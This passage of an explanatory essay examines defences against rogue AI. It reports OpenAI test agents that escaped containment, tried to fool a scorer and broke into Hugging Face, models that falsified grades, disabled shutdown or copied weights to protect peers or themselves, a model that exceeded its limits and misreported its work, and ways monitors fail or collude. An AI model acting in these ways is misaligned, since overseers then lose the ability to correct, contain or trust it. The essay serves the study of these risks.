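In July 2026, something closer to that contest happened by accident while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a practice target and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

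Agents had been leaving each other notes on an internal software service since May, before the main test. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the service as a message board. They advised that the test could continue. On 4 July heavy use by the agents crashed the service, and the investigation found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, tightened the rules and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

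By 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Because of a mistake in the test, many had received impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the hidden code for any task. But they believed that the scoring system would check the record of their work and reject any code they had got by cheating, so they tried to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have passed by just handing in their codes.

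One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to learn something for the group. The agents also guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, might hold useful material about the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on it. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked rather than steal the answers.

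Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They gained administrator-level control of one cluster of computers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

The agents worked quickly. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from a period of four and a half days, according to the timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's own systems.

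According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI helped the company detect a break-in. A language model sorts through the company's security signals to separate real threats from everyday noise, and the connections between several signals exposed the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse the record of the attack. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the passwords and keys involved, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

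Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a victim from a hacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. This is a small, real case of the handicap that otto.barten and Martin describe, in which rules restrict defenders but not attackers. It is also easy to fix, because companies can arrange access for trusted defenders beforehand. Hugging Face also advises others to have their own model ready.

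OpenAI took much longer to find out that the attackers were its own agents.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 | An alarm at OpenAI reveals an attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with Hugging Face and begins containment |
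| 23 | OpenAI's staff report that all work with the main model's family has stopped |
| 29 | OpenAI finds another version of the model still in use and shuts it down |

Eleven days passed between the escape and the alarm, and OpenAI took ten more to shut down the last version it found. OpenAI was searching its own computers, over which it had full authority, for models that were not known to be hiding. Defenders searching other people's machines for a rogue AI would probably need longer.

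Hugging Face detected the intruders, removed them and rebuilt the affected machines, but the incident is not clearly a win for defence. Many of the agents stopped working early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. The attack may have faded partly because the agents' test runs were ending. The agents were also trying to get a good score. If they had been trying to survive, they might have spent those days hiding copies of themselves.

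AI defence did best at explaining the attack afterwards. The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, but people decided it was not serious enough to stop the test. Hugging Face has since changed its own alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

Even the explanations were not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 long records of agents' work, too much for three people to read. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits on AI analysts to help, which they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the records they checked, agents had disguised some of what they did. If a rogue AI learned to do this on a large scale, a protective AI could end up studying evidence that the rogue AI had written.

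OpenAI says the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. That is encouraging for OpenAI's customers but less relevant to a rogue AI, which would not run itself with those instructions.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". It is hard to dispute that the attack was a major warning shot, since hundreds of AI agents broke into a technology company without any person telling them to, using models that will soon be outdated.

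### Biology and persuasion

Software is a favourable case for defenders because a patch is also software, and can spread as fast as the attack. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument works best in such a domain. In biology, the defence may differ in kind from the attack. A virus copies itself from person to person, but people have to manufacture, test, transport and inject a vaccine. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published, and American regulators authorised it that December. AI could speed up the design of a vaccine without much shortening the later stages.

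otto.barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring attack, though they call their ratings speculative. They mention vaccines that would spread by themselves, which would match the speed of a virus, but nobody could refuse such a vaccine and they are unsure that it would be legal or acceptable. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet seem to let small groups threaten the survival of a society. They considered stockpiled countermeasures, safeguards on AI models and tighter control of dangerous materials, and said they had found no satisfactory answer for the day when it does.

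Persuasion is harder to assess. An AI that lies can tell whatever story works best, while an honest AI adviser is limited to the truth and can help only if the person listens. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss experiment in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than people did. The experiment measured only attack, because its participants had no AI adviser to warn them. At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, the expert who expected AI to fix software flaws quickly thought defenders were much weaker against attacks on human trust.

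### Limits that intelligence cannot break

Defenders might not have to keep pace with a superintelligence if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits, which are also the basis of Gruetzemacher's case for shutdowns. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), Vermeer and his RAND colleague Heitzenrater propose building such limits into American infrastructure. Their suggestions include encryption, metal enclosures that block radio signals, slow connections, and air gaps, which physically separate a computer from any outside network. They hypothesise that such measures can work.

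Encryption is the clearest example. A common kind of key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. A billion machines, each trying a billion billion keys a second, would need more than 10⁴² years to try them all. If the encryption has no hidden weakness, an attacker cannot guess the key, however intelligent it is.

Slowing a connection, like partially shutting down the internet, holds back a large model but not a short message. If a power station could send out only 100 bits a second, a rogue AI with one terabyte of weights would need about 2,500 years to copy itself out, but a 20-character password would take less than two seconds.

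People are the weak point in a protective system because someone has to control access to it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to act together, so that an AI would have to persuade all of them. If it had an independent 10% chance of persuading each person, its chance of persuading all of a team of five would be one in 100,000. With a 50% chance for each, it would be about one in 32. The five decisions may not be independent, since a forged order from their boss could fool everyone at once. An AI that could approach a thousand such teams would also have many more chances to succeed.

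Critics answer that human attackers have already beaten several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet program damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 even though their control computers had no connection to the internet. Mathematically sound encryption has often failed because somebody gave away a password, and a metal enclosure is useless once somebody opens the door. A superintelligence might also discover physics that today's designers have not thought of, or new weapons, which encryption cannot stop.

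Defence is also difficult because there is so much to protect. An AI that could kill one person in a hundred and threaten to do it again could rule humanity without destroying it. Preventing that would mean protecting nuclear and chemical weapons, food and water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars in every country that has them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater say that experts would have to check the safeguards thoroughly and repeatedly, which could take years, and a fast-improving AI would not leave that much time.

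Their approach still has an advantage over making each AI system safe. A valve that only a person standing beside it can open would resist a rogue AI, a terrorist using an open model and a government using an obedient AI in the same way. The defender need not know which of them is attacking, or trust any AI to help. Engineers could also begin with the few hundred most dangerous valves and switches, without waiting for proof that the whole world can be made safe.

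## Whether a protective AI would stay on the human side

Unlike a valve that only a person can open, a protective AI has to be loyal to humans, because the skills it needs to find and stop a hostile system would also let it help that system or pursue its own aims.

If people know how to align a strong protective AI, they could presumably align the other AI systems too, and would have little left to fear from them. If they don't know how, the protector is one more powerful system they can't trust.

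### One careful project or every careless one

The first half of the dilemma is weaker, because knowing how to align AI would not make everyone do it. The engineer Eric Drexler points out in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that the people who deploy AI might be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. If 1,000 organisations built powerful AI and each had an independent 99% chance of aligning it, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A single protector built with the same skill would have a 99% chance of being aligned.

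Its builders might also do better than average at keeping it on the human side. They could give it one job, limit access to a few people, and accept high running costs. A company that sells agents to millions of customers has much less freedom to do this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a narrow protector could be both safe and strong enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, he argues that a safe but weak system achieves nothing if somebody else can build a dangerous one a few months later. The protector would have to do something drastic enough to stop all the others, such as destroying every graphics processor in the world, an example he gives but does not recommend. An AI that could do this could also kill everyone, so its builders would have to keep it safe by design and could not rely on it being too weak to do harm.

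He also doubts that developers can confine an AI's abilities to one job. A system that has learned to drive red cars can drive blue ones, and a program that can break into any computer to delete a rogue AI can break in for other reasons.

This argument is most convincing if one AI has to stop every rival on its own. The protector would have less to do if a treaty restricted rivals' access to chips, as Yudkowsky's institute now proposes, or if better security and software with fewer flaws made attacks harder. A more limited protector that only checked other systems' actions might then be enough, though it would still not cover an AI that had escaped. Vermeer's hunter faces the same conflict between strength and control.

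### Whether AI systems would side with each other

If people can't fully trust a protective AI, they could have other AI systems watch it. This fails if the systems collude against the people who set them to check each other.

Yudkowsky thinks that in a world with 20 superintelligences that all want different things, the natural outcome is that the 20 cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. They could study each other's code to work out which promises the others would keep, and humans would be excluded from the agreement because they couldn't do this.

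He imagines an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and is designing tiny machines for its owners. A second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the designs for danger. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that let a harmful design through. If the checker could verify the commitment, it would have a reason to approve the design even though it has no interest in staples.

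The checker might join the plot even if its aims differ from those of the plotting AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the checker values half the universe at 50 and continued service to people at 1. If it reports the plot, it gets 1. If it joins, it gets 50 if the plot works and nothing if people catch it, so joining is the better choice whenever the plot has more than a 2% chance of working. A checker with more modest wants, which valued half the universe at only 2, would need the plot to have a better than even chance.

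Human rivals have made such bargains. At a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, European powers that had often fought each other agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on systems that have far-reaching aims and can verify each other's commitments. He says that human-level intelligence would not be enough for such verification, so the argument predicts little about the AI monitors that companies use today.

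Drexler thinks people can make collusion fail even among superintelligent systems. He set out the case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and says that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had urged him to publish the idea around 1990. He compares the conditions that help and hinder collusion:

| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
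| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| What the plot needs | Only some of them | All of them |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | A few narrow channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Single, with little sight of what others do |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Withheld |

Drexler would divide a large task among separate systems. Some would propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan with advice from other systems, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and separate systems would monitor the budget and the results. The systems that answer questions would not remember earlier answers, so one could not help another in return for earlier help. Drexler argues that developers already have ordinary reasons to work this way, since competing proposals and independent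 critics improve the answers.

Suppose a plan contains a hidden danger and each critic has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is about 12% with 20 critics and about 0.5% with 50. A plot that needs every critic's silence therefore becomes harder to keep secret as more critics join.

One objection is that separated systems will be too weak to matter, or else one of them will be so capable that aligning it poses the whole alignment problem. Drexler replies that his argument puts no limit on intelligence. He claims only that collusion is fragile under conditions that are natural to arrange. But Yudkowsky could answer that sufficiently intelligent systems would not need to exchange messages, because each could work out what the others would do. The 50 critics would then make a single decision. Giving two AI systems opposite aims would be the surest way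 to set them against each other, but no one can yet do this reliably.

Neither man can prove his case without superintelligent systems to test. For weaker systems, Drexler's conditions are sensible precautions, but they suit some kinds of protective AI much better than others. A guardrail can check each proposed action separately and keep no memory of it. A hunter has to keep track of where it has been, coordinate with other copies of itself and make thousands of connected decisions, so it meets nearly all the conditions that help collusion.

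The agents that attacked Hugging Face had most of those things too, including related models and a shared message board. Having many agents did not prevent the attack, because it could happen without all of them joining in.

### Three monitors or the same monitor three times

Monitors can also fail together without any plot. Suppose that a company uses three AI monitors and that each misses 20% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share that all three miss is

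0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If they all miss the same attacks, the share is still 20%, and the company has paid for two monitors that add nothing.

Most real cases would fall between these. In the table below, each monitor still misses 20% of attacks. Some of those misses come from a blind spot that all the monitors share, and the rest are independent.

| Attacks in the common blind spot | Missed by all of three monitors | Missed by all of ten monitors |
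|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | about 0.00001% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

Even a small blind spot that the monitors share soon matters more than the number of monitors. An intelligent attacker makes this worse, because once it finds the blind spot, it can send all its attacks through it.

Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks, and the monitor missed half of them every time. The results imply that it caught at least 23% of the attacks in an average run. If its errors had been independent from one run to the next, it should have missed only about three attacks all ten times. The errors were strongly correlated, so running the same monitor again was a poor substitute for an independent check. According to Axios, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, attacked the company's system for three weeks and found several weaknesses that Anthropic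 hadn't known about, some of which Anthropic has since repaired.

Buying monitors from different companies should help, but the monitors may share weaknesses because developers train their models on much of the same internet text and with similar methods. Combining different kinds of checks might help more. A simple program that blocks every large file transfer can't favor other AIs or be talked into an exception, though it will also block harmless transfers. Checks whose errors are independent are safer together, but they also produce more false alarms in total. If three such checks each wrongly stop 5% of harmless actions, and any one of them can stop an action, together they stop about 14% of harmless actions.

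### Models that protected other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues at two Californian universities tested whether AI models would supervise each other honestly. They gave one model an ordinary job, such as grading another model's work or tidying a server that held the other model's weights. If the first model did the job faithfully, the other would be shut down. The researchers never asked it to prevent the shutdown, and only let it learn how the two had worked together in the past.

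Researchers tested eight models from six developers, and all of them sometimes protected another AI model. Some gave it false grades, some disabled the shutdown mechanism, and some copied its weights to another server. The rate of protection reached 99% when the two models had worked well together, but models sometimes protected even an uncooperative one. Models were also more likely to resist their own shutdown when another model was present. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that this rate rose from 1% to 31% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

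One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly refused the job openly and called the shutdown unethical. An open refusal is far easier for a supervisor to deal with than a false report, because the supervisor at least knows that somebody else must do the checking.

The experiment counts against a defence that relies on models from rival companies to expose each other, but it does not show that the models were loyal to AI as such. Members of a research fellowship repeated parts of it with five models and describe the results in *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026). They confirmed that models favoured their peers, and favoured good colleagues more, but the size of the effect was less stable. Their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. Potter's team also got different numbers when it reran that model with the same set-up.

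The fellows then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, so they are unlikely to be secretly siding with other AIs. A less alarming explanation is that training against causing harm has taught them to spare anyone they work with. Lenient models would still be bad monitors, but their owners might correct leniency more easily than hostility.

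Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team did not know the cause. Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research which found that models' efforts to save themselves in earlier experiments came largely from prompts that stressed how important their goal was. Without that emphasis, the risk fell almost to zero, but Song said her team's prompts did not contain it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that prompt wording affected how often models resisted their own shutdown, but some models interfered up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told not to.

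Training may also shift misbehaviour from one kind to another instead of removing it. The fellows tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its later training. The combined rate of misbehaviour hardly changed, from 16.3% to 15.1%. But the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of pretending to comply under observation rose from 0.7% to 5%. A developer who measured only the copying would have thought the training had worked. The pattern may not hold for larger models.

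### A more capable model that strayed further

OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in September 2026, for ordinary work for customers, but the model's faults would matter in a protective AI too. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond its authorised limits without asking and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor.

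It was also better at finishing difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised behaviour. A hunter would need to be very persistent, since its opponent would obstruct it in every way possible. Its owners would also depend on its reports. If it said it had deleted the last copy of a rogue AI, they might reconnect the networks on its word.

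The decline from one version to the next suggests that a trustworthy protector may not have trustworthy successors. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause. However, the testing worked as intended, because OpenAI found the problem before customers had the model.

Monitoring also had a success that month. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around an internet filter during training, and the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, Mint reports. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

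### How far the tests reach

Tests can show that a monitor is unfit much more easily than they can show that it is fit. If a monitor passes all of 300 realistic tests, the usual statistical rule says its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, it could let through 100 of 10,000 dangerous actions. This estimate also assumes that the monitor behaves the same way in real use as in the tests, but models often recognise when they are being tested.

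Results for today's models are even weaker evidence about much stronger ones. Yudkowsky argues that some problems will not appear until a system is capable enough to hide them, and that developers cannot safely practise on systems that would kill them if the training failed. If he is right, developers could not repeat the most important test after a failure.

Measuring several generations of models could reveal a trend, but the trend might be hard to interpret. In the Qwen3.5 family of Chinese models, the fellows found that larger models generally protected their peers less, though not at every increase in size. Perhaps the larger models had learned more from their safety training. The fellows also suggest that smaller models may be worse at noticing tests, in which case the larger ones may have behaved better only because they knew they were being tested. Whether the results are a reason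 to trust or distrust a stronger protector depends on which explanation is right.

This is partly why new experiments seldom settle the wider argument. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the present state of AI but not about what will happen. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about human survival. An optimist and a pessimist can both accept that today's monitors miss many attacks and still disagree about whether engineers will fix the monitors in time.

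### Who commands the protector

Even if a protective AI were perfectly obedient, whoever commanded it could misuse it. If it could defeat any other AI, its commander could use it to disable the computers of a rival army, a newspaper or an opposition party.

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks the fear of AI escaping control has distracted people from this older problem. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he asks who will control those who control the AI, and writes that oligarchy or tyranny "may not be much better than AI Armageddon". He describes an unlikely but catastrophic future in which a few companies in the United States and China absorb much of the world economy and merge with their countries' security services. They could then punish a whole country by cutting off the AI it relied on. Protective AI would make this threat especially strong. Before any quarrel with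 a foreign company or its government, a government that rented its defences from that company would have to consider what would happen if the service stopped.

Carvalho's main remedies are competition policy and changes to political institutions. If several companies or countries have protectors of similar strength, none can easily dominate the others. Bengio's network of non-profit labs follows the same idea. But close competitors have less time to make their systems safe, and every additional protector is another system that could go wrong. The balance also might not last. If AI takes over AI research, the first company to automate it could turn a lead of a few months into one that no regulator can reverse.

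Command could also be divided, so that a protector might act only if its operator, a court and a committee of parliament all approved. As with monitors, this helps much less if the three can fail together, and a party that wins the government may also appoint the judges and lead the committee. Divided command is also slow. If each body independently has a 90% chance of approving a necessary action in time, all three will do so only about 73% of the time.

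Developers could also train the protector to obey the law rather than its owner, so that it would refuse an illegal order from a chief executive or a president. Outside inspectors would have to verify that no insider had secretly trained it to be loyal to someone else, and finding a hidden loyalty is at least as hard as finding any other hidden aim. Laws are often unclear in an emergency, and a ruler with a legislative majority can change them.

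Governments could forbid companies from keeping their strongest models to themselves, so that everyone could buy whatever the leading company used. This would narrow the gap between the company and the public, but it would also give criminals access to the same models. Selling only to approved buyers would keep out some criminals, but it would give a great deal of power to whoever approved the buyers.

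All of these checks have to be in place before the protector becomes stronger than everything else. After that, a court could order its owner to hand it over, but the police enforcing the order would rely on computers the protector could switch off.

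## What people could still do once AI systems were in control

An AI system that could switch off police computers might still need people to repair its own. If AI had taken control, people's chances would depend on whether it still needed them for work like this.

If AI systems controlled access to electricity, money and medicine, and no court or parliament could overrule them, people could shut them down only if they could still reach the switches. A strike would work only if the systems needed the strikers' work. A law would need officials whose obedience still mattered, and a new protective AI would need chips that the ruling systems had not taken. Every remedy depends on people having something that the systems need or cannot seize. Without that, people could only hope that the systems cared about them or broke down on their own.

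Nobody has lived under AI rule, so the nearest evidence comes from people who lived under dictators or foreign occupiers and sometimes removed them without weapons.

### Why human rulers need obedience

The American political scientist Gene Sharp set out the theory behind such campaigns in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). A dictator's power depends on other people collecting taxes, driving trains and guarding prisons for him, and they can stop. Sharp listed six sources of a ruler's power: people's belief that he has a right to command, the number who help him, their skills, the habits that make them obey, material resources, and the ability to punish. Even punishment depends on obedience, because somebody has to carry it out. Sharp therefore argued that resisters should try to draw soldiers, officials and businesses away from the ruler instead of fighting him.

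Political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or free a territory between 1900 and 2006, according to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%, according to Wikipedia's *Erica Chenoweth*. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for the type of government, its repression and its military strength, but other differences could still explain part of it. For example, a movement may stay peaceful because it already has wide support.

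Successful movements usually worked in the way Sharp described. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) gives the example of Serbia in 2000, where security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions. Large movements have an advantage because more of their members know a soldier, an official or an employer.

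Nonviolent campaigns succeeded as much as 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time from 2010 to 2019. Only 8% of violent campaigns succeeded in that later decade. Chenoweth blames the decline in nonviolent success mainly on changes in the movements. Their peak participation averaged 1.3% of the population, down from 2.7% in the 1990s, and they relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes. Many organised online, which brought out crowds quickly but also made it easier for governments to watch them. More than half had a violent fringe, and governments sometimes sent in agents to provoke the violence.

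An AI ruler could exploit most of these weaknesses better than any secret police. It could read every message on the networks it controlled and run thousands of fake activists at once. Resisters would have to organise face to face, which is slow.

### Rulers who need no soldiers or teachers

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung saw a gap in Sharp's theory long before anyone applied it to AI. A ruler who wants people's land but not their labour loses little when they stop working. Galtung thought people in this position needed help from others who were closer to the ruler and whose cooperation the ruler did need.

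In 1942, during the German occupation of Norway, most of the country's teachers refused to join a Nazi teachers' organisation. The government arrested about 1,000 of them and sent hundreds to forced labour in the Arctic, but the others held out, and it abandoned the plan because it needed teachers to run the schools. An AI ruler that wanted to indoctrinate children could do the teaching itself, so it would not need teachers' cooperation.

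AI could replace several of Sharp's six sources of power. It would have its own skills, and it could copy itself instead of recruiting helpers. With enough armed robots, it could also punish people without relying on soldiers. In 2011, Bahrain's monarchy crushed a nonviolent movement, backed by Saudi troops in the country. Foreign soldiers are less likely to have friends in the crowd, and robots would have none. Chenoweth points out that brutality often brings more people onto the streets, but a bigger crowd threatens a ruler mainly by winning over people the ruler relies on.

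A small group could still have a lot of power if the AI needed its particular work. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, and it closed all but three checkpoints. Most people in Hong Kong could not have put the same pressure on the government by staying home from work.

A strike's success also depends on whether the strikers can hold out longer than the AI. Suppose a tenth of the AI's remaining chips fail each year and chip workers refuse to make more. The AI would still have about half its chips after six and a half years. If it cut off the strikers' food and electricity, they would have to give in long before then. Refusing to repair power lines could hurt the AI within days of a bad storm, but the same lines may supply the strikers' hospitals.

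Strikers could hold out longer if they had their own supplies. Gandhi put as much weight on building independent institutions as on refusing to cooperate, and Chenoweth cites Poland's Solidarity as another movement that gained strength this way. Local food stockpiles, wells and clinics would serve the same purpose under AI rule. They resemble the reserves Gruetzemacher wants for surviving a shutdown.

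The AI could also try to split the strikers. If a chip plant has 2,000 engineers and can run with 500, a strike will stop it only if more than 1,500 join. The AI might offer engineers large salaries to keep working, or threaten their families. It might be able to manipulate them instead. *AI Takeover Failsafes* cites Truth Terminal, a chatbot that it says built up $50 million by manipulating an online audience, without formally owning anything. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* describes a much worse possibility, in which an AI in control demands that one part of the population kill another. Human rulers have organised genocides in this way with simple weapons.

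### What AI would need to manage without people

People would lose this leverage once AI could maintain itself. Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, came across this question in 2025 while studying whether AI could make humanity extinct. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need to do it:

- the aim of causing extinction
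- control of the physical systems that would do the killing, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

An AI could rule people without the first. It would need some form of the second and third to take power, so how much influence people kept afterwards would depend on the fourth.

RAND's plague scenario shows why an AI trying to wipe out humanity would probably need to be able to operate without human maintainers. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the species. The AI would have to keep hunting survivors after most of its maintainers were dead. By then the infrastructure it ran on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the RAND report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see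 if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

An AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to keep some people alive for as long as it needed them to maintain it. That would protect humanity from extinction, but not from servitude. The protection would also fail if the AI misjudged what it needed or did not care about its own survival. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI already in control could wait until robots had replaced its human maintainers before deciding what to do with people.

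In 2026 AI was still a long way from maintaining itself. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, roughly one for every 800 workers worldwide. Most were arms that repeated a few movements in one place and needed technicians to set up and repair them. *AI Takeover Failsafes* treats the point at which robots maintain energy and supply chains as the most important threshold.

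Making chips without people would be harder still. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Chip plants also need very pure gases and chemicals. An AI would have to automate most of this supply chain or keep people working in the parts it couldn't automate.

*AI Takeover Failsafes* offers guesses of 10 to 20 years for robot maintenance and decades for chip factories. These may be too long because they seem to assume that people still decide what to build. An AI in control could order factories to switch from cars to repair robots. If it started with 1% of the robots it needed and doubled their number every year, it would have enough in under seven years. People might also build many of the robots before the AI takes control. Researchers at RAND warn that once advanced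 robots are common, a software update could be enough to put them under a hostile AI's control.

People could try to keep AI dependent on them, for example with licensed chips. *AI Takeover Failsafes* describes a harsher version, in which the hardware destroys itself if people stop confirming that it may keep running. An AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to protect the people who gave the confirmation, but just as good a reason to threaten them or forge their signal. People would also have to install the hardware beforehand, because an AI already in control would be unlikely to allow it.

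### Who would have the chips

Protective AI would be one of the hardest remedies to start developing after a takeover. Training a strong model takes thousands of specialised chips, and whoever controlled the data centres would have most of them. Resisters would have only the chips they had hidden or could collect.

Suppose that they gathered 1,000 gaming graphics cards, each able to perform 10¹⁴ calculations a second, and got 40% of that speed in training. They would reach 10²⁴ calculations, the limit in the treaty that Scher and his colleagues drafted, after

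10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 million seconds, or more than nine months.

Leading companies train with far more, so the resisters' model would probably be much weaker than the one in control. At 300 watts each, the cards would also use about as much electricity as 250 American homes, which an AI running the grid could easily detect.

Running an existing open model takes far fewer chips than training a new one. Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers to analyse the break-in of July 2026. A copy that people had stored before a takeover could help them repair a generator or diagnose an illness without asking the ruling AI systems, but it would be unlikely to defeat those systems. In Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, people start with 99% of the resources and can expect to keep that share. After a takeover they would start with perhaps 1%, and even copying the ruling systems'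 strategy perfectly would not increase it. The stored model might also share the fault that had turned the ruling systems against people, and resisters in hiding would find it hard to test for this.

People would do much better to get hold of a working data centre. They could get one if its staff changed sides and could keep the machines running on the centre's own power supply. Protective AI would then depend, as a strike does, on people in important jobs refusing to work for the AI systems in control. A rival AI with its own chips could also offer help, but people would have no good way of knowing what it would do after it won.

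### Three degrees of dependence

The defences would fare very differently depending on how many people the AI still needed.

| Defence | AI needs people in most jobs | AI needs people in a few places | AI needs nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective AI | Possible if staff hand over data centres | Small hidden systems, unless the key workers control chips | Small hidden systems, or help from a rival AI |
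| Shutdown | Workers can reach many of the switches | Possible only where people still run the machines | Hurts people more than the AI |
| Law | Officials and companies can still carry it out | Useful if the key workers follow it | Nobody with power to enforce it |
| Mass refusal | Strong if enough people join | Depends on the key workers, with others feeding and hiding them | Costs the AI almost nothing |

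In the first case, "control" is almost too strong a word, because the AI would need billions of people to keep obeying it. A court could not arrest an AI, but it could help by declaring the AI's orders void. That would tell millions of officials and workers at once that they had a right to refuse, which could weaken the first of Sharp's sources of power, the belief that a ruler is entitled to command.

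In the second case, people's influence would depend on who the key workers are and how the AI treats them. These workers would be the people closest to the ruler in Galtung's sense. But a few thousand engineers are much easier to watch, pay or imprison than a whole population. They could also lose their influence through a single mistake, such as training the robots that replace them.

In the third case, people would have little to bargain with. *AI Takeover Failsafes* includes one measure that might still help, which is to set up remote communities in advance, with seeds, hand tools and no electronics. According to the paper, these would probably stay out of AI's reach for longer than most last-resort measures would keep working, because AI cannot yet attack remote places by itself. Such a community might keep some people alive and free for a time, but it would not free anyone else.

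An AI in power would probably try to move from the first case to the third as fast as it could, and people might not notice. For example, it could keep paying people for work it no longer needed so that they would not strike while strikes could still hurt it. Resistance would work best early, but that is also when people would know least about the AI's intentions.

### Could AI rule last forever?

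According to the lock-in argument, people who could not overthrow an AI could not outlast it either, even though human dictatorships end sooner or later.

In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could be a world government or an AI that had defeated all its rivals. According to *What is Lock-In?*, the physicist Jess Riedel uses this idea to define lock-in, which occurs when an AI singleton has values that do not change.

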